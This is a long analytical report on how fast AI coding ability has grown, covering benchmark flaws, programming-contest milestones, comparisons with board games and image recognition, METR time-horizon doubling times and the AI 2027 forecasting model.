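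Some of these faults don't lower scores, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. Other faults affected 23–25% of the tasks, and most of these could make a correct solution fail. A score of 80.3% means that models passed some of those tasks too. Results also vary with the scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, measured GPT-5.4 at 50.5% with a basic command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

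Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Engineers corrected unclear instructions, and a second engineer checked each correction by solving the task from the new text alone. The revised benchmark has 642 tasks, and models cannot use the web while solving them. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from flaws in the test, though the models may still have seen some of the fixes in training.

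These results leave almost no room for further milestones. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, a difference of 0.6 halvings. The 95% range for Opus 5's error rate is 0.2% to 1.6%, or three halvings. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 especially hard tasks, but these don't reliably separate the top four systems either.

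## How long AI took to go from beginner to expert in contests and other skills

Programming contests can still measure AI's progress after scores on a fixed benchmark have reached their maximum, because organisers write new problems each time and rank entrants against one another. On Codeforces, the largest contest site, AI rose from about the median contestant to the top 0.2% between February 2022 and December 2024, and the last part of that rise took only three months. Beating the best human contestants took another 9 to 19 months, depending on the contest.

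### From the median contestant to the top 0.2%

DeepMind's AlphaCode, the first system near the median, wrote up to a million programs for each problem and submitted at most ten. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues estimated where it would have finished in 10 Codeforces contests. On average, 54.3% of contestants would have done better, but the figure ranged from 20.9% in one contest to 73.9% in another. AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile in December 2023. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers the next two systems, o1-ioi (a version of o1 with extra training in programming) and an early version of o3.

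| System | Announced | Share of people it outranked | Months since previous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | 46% | – |
| AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | 85% | 22 |
| o1-ioi | September 2024 | 93% | 9 |
| o3 | December 2024 | 99.8% | 3 |

Each interval is less than half as long as the one before, but the systems do not mark equal steps in skill. Counting how many times the share of people ahead of the AI halved gives a fairer comparison. That share fell from 54.3% to 15%, then to 7% and then to 0.2%, which is 1.9, 1.1 and 5.1 halvings. Each halving took about 12 months in the first interval, about 8 months in the second and less than three weeks in the third.

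Part of the final jump comes from the choice of figure for o1-ioi. With software OpenAI built to pick the most promising of the model's answers, o1-ioi reached the 98th percentile. Using that figure, the halving time fell from about 12 months to 3 months and then to 4 weeks. Progress still accelerates, but less of it falls in the last three months.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Programming Is Hard* (2022) notes that AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months, well above its average position within contests. Starting from the top 28% would halve the progress in the first interval. In OpenAI's 2024 figures, a slightly higher rating of 1258 reached only the 62nd percentile. Either the people on the site had become stronger or OpenAI counted a different group.

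Ratings avoid some of these problems. Codeforces ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, where the chance that contestant A finishes ahead of contestant B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, wherever the two contestants are on the scale.

Near the top, a large difference in rating makes only a small difference in percentile, because few people are spread over a wide range of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rating of 808 (11th percentile) and o1-preview had 1258 (62nd), a difference of 450 points and 51 percentiles. The strongest people are about 900 points above o3's rating of 2724, but only 0.2 of a percentile above it. In November 2026, the contestant Kevin114514 had a rating of 3659, high enough to finish ahead of o3 more than 99% of the time.

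### From the top 0.2% to first place

OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the 200 best active contestants on Codeforces. The very best human contestants still solved more problems than o3, over 85% of those in the contests they entered.

Nine months later, in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), while the best human team solved 11. University students compete in teams of three, sharing one computer, and have five hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission.

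The World Tour Finals of the Japanese site AtCoder are a harder test because they bring together 12 of the best contestants of any age. In 2025, OpenAI entered only the heuristic division, where contestants look for the best approximate solution to an open-ended problem. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* reported that OpenAI came second to Przemysław Dębiak, whose score was about 9.5% higher. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions.

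In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Its system scored all 8,300 points available in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, while the best human scored 4,300. The system had no internet access and took about three hours to solve one of the two hardest problems. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier. Dębiak guessed that people in the heuristic division would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI.

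The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, gives yearly results under the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. In 2024, o1-ioi finished in the 49th percentile. In 2025, only five of 330 contestants finished ahead of OpenAI's system. In August 2026, a system from Nvidia scored 535.4 out of 600, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Nvidia ran its system during the contest, before the problems became public, but the organisers did not supervise the run.

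Whether the last step, from o3's rank to winning contests, was slower depends on how it is measured. In calendar time, AI took 3 months to go from o1-ioi's rank to o3's. From there, it took 9 months to win at the ICPC and 19 months to win AtCoder's algorithm division. But the last step is much larger in rating points than it looks in percentiles. AI gained the 1,486 points between AlphaCode and o3 in 34 months, or about 9 months per 400 points. If AI reached Kevin114514's rating, 935 points above o3's, when it won at AtCoder, it took about 8 months per 400 points, which is only slightly faster. If it reached that rating when it won at the ICPC, it took about 4 months per 400 points.

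This calculation mixes data from different sites, and it understates AI's progress if the winning system was much better than the best person. But it shows that an interval ratio of 0.33, calculated from the dates of the three milestones before the top one, predicted the next interval poorly. A forecaster who applied that ratio in December 2024 would have expected the next interval to last one month.

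### General models only

AlphaCode and o1-ioi were built for contests. Without them, the record covers only models that companies made for general use. These models succeeded in contests much later, which makes the rise look far more sudden.

OpenAI's technical report gave GPT-4 a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile. The later ratings come from OpenAI's 2025 paper, which used different contests, so the first gain is less certain than the others.

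| Model | Announced | Rating | Percentile | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | Below 5th | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11th | 30 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | 89th | 216 |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8th | 350 |

General models passed the median about two and a half years after AlphaCode came near it, but no specialised system reached the 99.8th percentile before they did. Going from the median to the top 0.2% therefore took AI 34 months if specialised systems are counted and 3 months if they are not. General models went from near-beginner to near-expert between May and December 2024.

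The rate of progress also depends on which dates are used. OpenAI published o1's rating in September 2024, but the public could then use only o1-preview, rated 1258, and o1-mini, rated 1650, as a contestant pointed out in a Codeforces discussion started by sberens. OpenAI released o1 in December and o3 the following April. Measured by release dates and o1-preview's rating, the successive gains after GPT-4o were about 110, 140 and 260 points a month, so progress still speeds up, but more gradually. With o1-mini's rating instead, they were about 210, 8 and 260, which shows no steady pattern.

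Most of the jump came after companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. OpenAI used this training for o1 and o3 but not for GPT-4o. The short intervals between milestones may therefore end once companies can no longer scale up this training as quickly.

General models have kept improving since then. The model that won at AtCoder in 2026 was comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of added software that let it use more computing power per problem. In November 2026, journalists gave public models a Codeforces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a contest five days earlier. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题* (2026), their article on the Chinese portal NetEase, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both programs gave the same answers as a slow but reliable program on 10,000 small test cases. This is weaker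 evidence than a contest result because the journalists did not submit the programs to Codeforces, and the people in the contest had seven problems to solve in two hours.

### Attempts and computing power

A model's rank depends on how many attempts it makes and how much computing power it uses. For each Codeforces problem, o3 generated 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function selected up to ten to submit. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, but o3's first submission was one of them. On another, 12 were correct, and o3 needed nine submissions. A single program picked at random would have had about a 1% chance or less of being correct on either problem.

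Changing how a system chooses among its answers can improve its performance as much as a new model can. Without any selection software, o1-ioi had a Codeforces rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the sample tests raised it to 2092, and OpenAI's full selection method raised it to 2214. The total gain of 407 points means the model with the full method would be favored by about 10 to 1 over the same model without selection software.

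The limit on submissions made an even bigger difference at the IOI. In 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the 49th percentile. It would have averaged 156 if it had chosen its submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, which put it around the 92nd percentile and was just enough for a gold medal, awarded to about the top twelfth of contestants.

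In a September 2024 discussion on Codeforces, one contestant argued that a system that generates 1,000 solutions and narrows them down to 10 could not become a grandmaster, which requires a rating of 2400. They reasoned that hard problems take several steps, and that the chance of getting every step right falls exponentially with the number of steps. This assumed that the error rate on each step would stay about the same. Three months later, o3 passed 2400 by more than 300 points while still choosing ten submissions from over 1,000 programs.

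More recent results depend just as much on the conditions. Nvidia's smaller model scored 291 at the 2025 IOI with one attempt per problem and 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3, with 50 submissions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that another small Nvidia model scored 439 with up to 2,000 generated programs and 508 with up to 5,000. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with a single attempt at a medium reasoning setting. The model had an advantage over human contestants on only one of three IOI tasks, though the contestants had up to 50 submissions per task and five hours.

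Nvidia's win at the 2026 IOI used up to 760 of its most advanced chips and generated 1,800 programs per problem. Ficek and colleagues describe it as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. They later ran a less specialised version five times. It averaged 522 points, but its lowest score was 495, just below the top contestant's, so the milestone of beating every contestant might have come later if the contest run had gone differently.

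The safest record for forecasting is one that keeps the number of attempts and the amount of computing power fixed. If developers allow more of both each year, the milestones come closer together even when the underlying models improve at a steady pace. Such gains are real if users can afford the same computing power, so they depend on its price.

### Who enters each contest

In 2025, GPT-5 reached a much lower percentile in informatics olympiads than the older o3 had reached on Codeforces the year before. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 contests held by 14 olympiads. GPT-5 ranked first among the models, at the 82nd percentile of human contestants. About 18% of contestants did better than GPT-5, while 0.2% did better than o3 on Codeforces.

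Olympiad contestants are a stronger group than Codeforces contestants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) explains that anyone can enter a Codeforces contest, while the IOI takes only students who have got through qualifying rounds. Being better than 82% of a selected group can require more skill than being better than 95% of everyone who signs up. The two tests also used different problems and ways of choosing answers, so one percentile can't be converted into the other. A decline in ability is unlikely to explain the lower IOI percentile, since GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems the same year.

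The human baseline may be changing too. Codeforces does not supervise its contests and had no rule against using AI until 14 September 2024. If people use AI to raise their ratings, a new model has to beat other AI systems as well as people. The effect was probably small at first, since contestants who relied on AI without having the skills themselves tended to lose rating, according to the same paper. The ICPC and IOI finals take place in person and ban AI, so they are a more stable reference.

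Problems also differ between sites. In September 2024, contestants found that o1-mini did well in AtCoder's beginner contests, which use mostly standard problems, but badly in the site's harder ones. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's agent finished 21st of 1,000 in an optimisation contest in May 2025. The agent later won a four-hour contest against 804 people. That contest was open to a wide range of entrants and was easier to win than the World Tour Finals.

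### Draughts, chess, Go, StarCraft and image recognition

Other skills have a longer record. *Range of human performance*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists the group's studies of how long AI took to cross the human range in several of them, including draughts, StarCraft and image classification. The chess and Go figures below come from the dates of well-known programs.

| Skill | Range crossed | Approximate time |
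|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to world champion | 40 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to world champion | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

In contest programming, 40 months passed between GPT-4's rating of 392 and OpenAI's win at AtCoder. That is about a tenth as long as AI took in the board games and about as long as it took in image classification, though the progress in programming covered a wider range of human ability.

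These totals don't show whether later steps were shorter. That requires intermediate dates, which are available for chess. Mac Hack, the first program to play in human tournaments, reached a club player's rating of roughly 1500 in the late 1960s. Belle became the first program with a master's title in 1983, at about 2200. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, rated about 2800, in 1997. The roughly 700-point gain from club player to master took about 16 years, and the roughly 600-point gain from master to champion took 14, so progress was close to steady at about 40 points a year.

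In Go, the stronger player can give the weaker one a head start of several stones. The program MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone head start in August 2008, Zen did so with four stones in March 2012, and AlphaGo won without a head start in October 2015. The head start fell by five stones in the first 43 months and by four in the next 43. Only five months after its October win, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a far stronger professional than its first opponent. Progress had been steady for seven years, then sped up after DeepMind combined neural networks with training in which the program played against itself, much as the jump in programming contests followed the new training method for reasoning.

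Error rates in image classification halved faster as they fell. The winning entries in the yearly ImageNet contest made errors on 16.4% of images in 2012, 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. At each year's pace, halving the error rate would take about 25 months, then 15, then 13. In percentage points, however, the yearly gains were 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1, so by that measure progress was slowest in the last year. Andrej Karpathy, who trained himself on the same task, made errors on 5.1% of images.

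The StarCraft history has a different limitation, which is that AI Impacts ends it at high professional level. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached that level in 2019, when it outranked 99.8% of active players. o3 reached the same percentile in contest programming while still well behind the best people. A history of contest programming that ended at that percentile would have stopped 19 months before OpenAI won at AtCoder.

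These skills do not support a general rule that later steps are shorter. In chess and Go, steps stayed about the same length for long periods, and progress in image classification sped up on one scale but not on another. A new method does seem able to shorten an interval abruptly, so the intervals before it are a poor basis for predicting those after it.

### Human levels on a single index

A forecaster can combine many tests instead of following one skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by using models' benchmark scores to estimate how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI has found that the best score on the index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

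The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on a closely related scale by treating each group as if it were a model. It then recorded when the leading models reached each group's score.

| Human level | Score | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

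The 95% range for the forecast runs from May 2027 to March 2028. The first two intervals are each a little over a year. The last is more than two years, but it covers a step twice as large as the others, so the pace per point on the scale is about constant. The method made this result almost inevitable, because the Lab extended a straight line through the scores of the leading models.

The range also leaves out much of the uncertainty about how well people perform. Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers have two, one from the best player of a game about recognising places and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took a mathematics test. Two studies gave domain experts the same set of science questions and found average scores of 81% and 70%, which is a large difference for a group that is treated as a single point on the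 scale.

A single scale of difficulty doesn't suit people and AI equally well either. The Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because people and AI find different tasks hard. With those included, average people scored higher than domain experts, because most of the average people's scores came from common-sense questions, which are easy for people but were difficult for AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

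None of the human scores in the main analysis comes from a programming test. The closest are from computer science students who used unfamiliar software to complete everyday tasks. In contests, AI passed the best programmers in July 2026, 15 months before the central forecast of October 2027 for top performers. So that forecast is a weak guide to when AI reaches any particular level in coding.

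## Whether the trend in task length has sped up

The time horizon gives the longest record of AI coding ability on a single scale, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2026. It has probably grown faster since about 2024 than it did before. It is much less clear whether growth is still speeding up, and measurement problems could account for a good part of the change.

### Two sets of doubling times

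METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. With 12 leading models up to o3, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than the horizon of any one model.

Some results already suggested that the pace had recently increased. o3's time horizon was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. Excluding tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than the full trend since 2019. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that part of this gap came from the SWE-bench task lengths, which are estimates for people who already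 know the code and may understate how long the easier tasks take an outsider.

In January 2026, METR revised the suite. It kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, updated some of them, and added 73 others. It then tested 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old suite.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
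| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest any model from before 2023, so the revised figure for the whole period still uses the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The figure came out the same as before, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

The 95% range for the revised figure since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. On the original suite it was 129 to 211 days, which overlapped heavily with the range for the whole period, 162 to 223 days. The speed-up was therefore uncertain before the revision and now looks fairly clear. METR gave no range for either of the figures since 2024, which rest on the fewest models.

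### Why these are not three successive intervals

The figures 196, 131 and 89 are each averages over many doublings, and their periods overlap, so a model released in 2025 counts towards all three. They are therefore not successive milestone intervals. Each figure is about two-thirds of the one before, so treating them as successive intervals would give an interval ratio of 0.67, far stronger acceleration than the 0.9 that Kokotajlo proposed.

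Overlapping periods can make a single change look like a steady acceleration. Suppose horizons doubled every 240 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days after that, and companies released models at an even rate until the end of 2025. Straight lines fitted from different starting years would give these doubling times:

| First year included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 180 days |
| 2020 | 168 days |
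| 2021 | 151 days |
| 2022 | 131 days |
| 2023 | 107 days |
| 2024 | 90 days |

The doubling time falls at every step, though the pace changed only once. Later starting years simply leave out more of the slow period.

Non-overlapping periods avoid this problem. The next table divides the record at GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024. It uses only the horizons at the start and end of each period, rounded to the nearest ten days.

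| Period | Days per doubling, original suite | Days per doubling, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 200 | 220 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 550 | 830 |
| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 | 90 |

On either suite, growth was steady for four years, nearly stopped for 14 months and then became about twice as fast as at first, so no single interval ratio describes it. The figures for those 14 months are very uncertain because the horizon less than doubled in that time and the error ranges of the models at the start and end overlap. Dividing the record at other models would also give different numbers.

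Comparing single years gives a different result. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. METR's later fit on the original suite gave 109 days for the two years combined, which is shorter than either. This can happen if horizons jumped around the start of 2025, or if the models released late in 2025 made the fitted line steeper. With so few models in each year, the estimates are too unstable to give a useful ratio between the two years.

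### Three explanations and what would separate them

The apparent speed-up could be continuous acceleration, in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the last. It could also be a single change of pace around 2024, perhaps because companies began training models to reason, with task length growing at a faster but constant rate since then. Some or all of the speed-up could also be a measurement effect, if the tasks or the statistics exaggerate how much stronger recent models are than older ones.

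If the trend is accelerating continuously, doubling times measured in separate periods after 2024 should keep falling, whereas they should level off if it sped up only once. The two are hard to tell apart over one year. The following horizons for the start of October 2026 assume different paces of growth from METR's horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Pace after November 2025 | Horizon in October 2026 |
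|---|---|
| A doubling every 196 days | 16 hours |
| A doubling every 131 days | 28 hours |
| A doubling every 89 days | 60 hours |
| 89 days at first, then 10% less each time | 90 hours |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 1.5. METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon is uncertain by more than that, so measuring a single later model could not show which row is right. Forecasters would need several years of measurements, or much smaller errors.

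A measurement effect should shrink or disappear when the same models attempt a different set of tasks whose lengths come from timing people, and it should not appear on scales that do not use human times. Retesting old models on new tasks would be the most direct check, but it is becoming harder. Companies have withdrawn some of the older models, and METR would have to make large changes to its test software to run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the revised suite.

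### How much the measurements contribute

The revision shows that the choice of tasks affects the measured trend. Horizons fell by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4 that METR retested, and from about 9 minutes to 5 or 6 for GPT-4o. They rose by 7% to 55% for the five models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards that have published horizons on both suites. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the revised suite better overall, but neither suite is a random sample of programming work, so neither gives the true trend.

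METR had also moved to new test software, which seems to have mattered much less. When it ran three models on the revised tasks with both the old and new software, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each changed by about a minute.

The lengths of the long tasks are a more serious concern, since METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa relayed a colleague's warning that consistent errors in the other lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Such errors would hardly affect the trend since 2019. The horizon doubled about 13 times from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5's horizon were really half as long, the average doubling time would rise by only 8%. But the horizon has doubled only six times since GPT-4o, so the same error would lengthen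 the average over that period by 20%, from 93 to 112 days.

Random errors in estimated task lengths can also bias the result, because the tasks with the longest listed times will tend to be ones that people overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for more hours than it should. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions found that about 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Limiting every task to eight hours cut the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. A second method added more random errors, measured how much they raised the horizon, and extrapolated back to a task suite with no errors. It suggested cutting the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Models before Opus 4.5 were not much affected.

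The same note describes a modelling error that METR had just corrected. When METR fitted a success curve to each model's results, its software penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the end of the suite, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. The error therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. METR had calculated its 131-day and 89-day doubling times before the correction, so both are probably a little too short. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 fell by the full 20%, the average doubling time since GPT-4o would rise from 93 to 99 days.

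The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve, a problem that matters most for the best models. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy, and these failures flattened the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves gave recent models 50% horizons up to 35% shorter. A few tasks can also change the estimate considerably. Excluding tasks with public solutions reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

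These effects overlap, so their percentages cannot be added. METR's standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes when it is fitted only to private tasks and corrected for errors in their lengths. If horizons had doubled every 196 days after GPT-4, they would have reached about 2.5 hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, or 3.8 hours starting from GPT-4's longer horizon on the original suite. The least favourable combination therefore removes most of the speed-up since 2023, but it still leaves Opus 4.6 above the old trend and requires resolving every doubtful choice against a speed-up.

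Other evidence makes a purely statistical explanation less likely. The speed-up since 2024 was already visible on the original suite, before the tasks changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human task times, also rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024. This evidence fits a real speed-up, somewhat exaggerated by the measurements, better than a measurement effect alone.

### Exponential and hyperbolic curves

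Another way to look for acceleration is to check whether a curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic plot fits the data better than a straight line. For models released from early 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential, which is a straight line on such a plot, fitted much better than either a linear trend or a hyperbola.

A hyperbola is a very strong form of acceleration. In its simplest form, the horizon on date t is

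h(t) = A / (T − t)

where A is a constant and T is the date on which the horizon becomes infinite. The horizon doubles each time the remaining period, T − t, halves. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, which is an interval ratio of 0.5. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes in a little over six years. On a hyperbola through those two points, the first doubling alone would have taken about three years, leaving the best model of early 2022 with a horizon of 4 seconds. Steady growth matches the models released in between far better.

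The poor fit of a hyperbola says little about milder acceleration. Raising T − t to a power k gives

h(t) = A / (T − t)^k

and an interval ratio of 2^(−1/k). At k = 1 this is the simple hyperbola. A ratio of 0.9 requires a k of about 6.6, and over a few doublings such a curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. METR's comparison also ended in March 2025, before most of the models behind the apparent speed-up existed. When Moss compared a wider range of trends on later data, exponential and superexponential curves fitted about equally well.

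The long-run data can therefore rule out intervals that have halved at every step since 2019, but not a ratio of 0.9 between successive intervals, or a ratio that fell below 1 only recently.

### What the October 2026 reanalysis supports

Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both have horizons in this range, so estimates of a speed-up since 2023 or 2024 start where the scale is least reliable. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their reanalysis gave values outside METR's 95% ranges. The near-standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may therefore partly reflect how the scale converts ability into minutes. For the strongest models, the different curves tried in the reanalysis almost coincide, so the recent end of the trend depends less on the choice of curve.

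Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved, without converting the result into human time. Their method gives every task a difficulty and every model an ability, and the log-odds of success depend on the difference between the two. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. If growth in horizons has sped up, so has growth in ability on this scale, and the conversion into human time is not the cause. But the result still depends on METR's choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's figures may be a better measure of this kind of ability than of a time horizon.

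Running the same tasks more often adds little information, so only more tasks can make the estimates much more precise. In 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if each attempt were independent.

### Too few long tasks

The greatest need is for more very long tasks. METR (2026) described the revised suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, when the suite was only weeks old. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours.

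In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a notice to its plot that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. If a model either always or never solves each of them, its success rate on these tasks can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and one faulty task changes it by 20 points. No task was longer than about 30 hours, so the 55-hour upper end comes entirely from extending the curve past the longest task.

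The range for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, covers 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly a year at 131 days each or about eight months at 89 days each. The result is therefore compatible with quite different paces, and a forecaster who used it to date a 16-hour milestone could be wrong by many months.

The record also became patchy. As of August 2026, METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. It does not test every notable release, and publishing a result can take much longer than the one or two weeks a test usually takes. If METR does not test the first model to pass a milestone, the recorded date for that milestone is too late.

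*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used METR's figures as of October 2026 to calculate a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131 days in January. Newer models had not visibly shortened the average doubling time, but few of them had usable horizons, and correcting the modelling error would have lengthened it.

### The new tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues introduced METR's longer suite on 20 November 2026, extending the scale again. The title of their update describes the capabilities of public models as rapidly improving and harder to measure. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, horizons still double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

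This pace fits GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a work week. Doubling every 110 days from Opus 4.5's horizon would give about 38 hours by October 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use. A 131-day doubling time would give 28 hours, and an 89-day one 60 hours. Doublings that start at 89 days and shorten by 10% each time would give 90 hours. Taken at face value, the reported horizon favours a single change of pace over continuous acceleration.

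The comparison is too rough to show whether the trend has sped up. It uses one horizon from the old task suite and one from the new, and "about a work week" is a rounded figure that reached the public second-hand. A factor-of-two error in either horizon would be enough to move the result to a different row of the predictions. Both suites also rely partly on estimated task lengths. The most useful evidence would be horizons for models from 2023 to 2026, all measured on the new suite.

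METR's assessment of Anthropic found a roughly twofold faster pace since October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary. This seems to point towards further acceleration, but the reported time horizons are far below what the same speedup would have produced. It would have cut the doubling time from 89 days to about 45, and horizons would have passed 600 hours by October 2026.

The two findings can both be right, because they rest on different measures. The assessment covers one company and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the time horizons cover public models from several companies. A gain on the index need not produce the same proportional gain in task length. The 110-day doubling time may also be an average over a longer period, which could hide a recent change. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

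## How much forecasts depend on the assumed speed-up, and how they have fared

To forecast when AI will code at expert level, a forecaster has to combine the measured trend in task length with guesses about how that trend will change. Lifland and Jurkovic published one of the most closely examined attempts, the model behind *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They have since corrected it, replaced it and revised the new model's forecasts three times. Their dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Changes in how much they assumed the intervals between milestones would shrink explain only a small part of either move.

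### The AI 2027 model

The model estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the coding in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The AI must also be efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

The calculation starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at the same reliability. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time (about 250 hours) and Lifland chose ten years (20,000 hours). Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and were timed against the best engineers, but set a longer target because METR's tests differ from that standard.

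Both used 4.5 months as the current doubling time, a compromise between the seven months that METR had measured since 2019 and the faster but less certain pace since 2024. They then allowed for three patterns, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more (interval ratios of 0.9, 1 and 1.1). The table shows how long each pattern takes to reach the two targets, before accounting for AI's help with research.

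| Target horizon | Doublings | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 10 | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
| 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |

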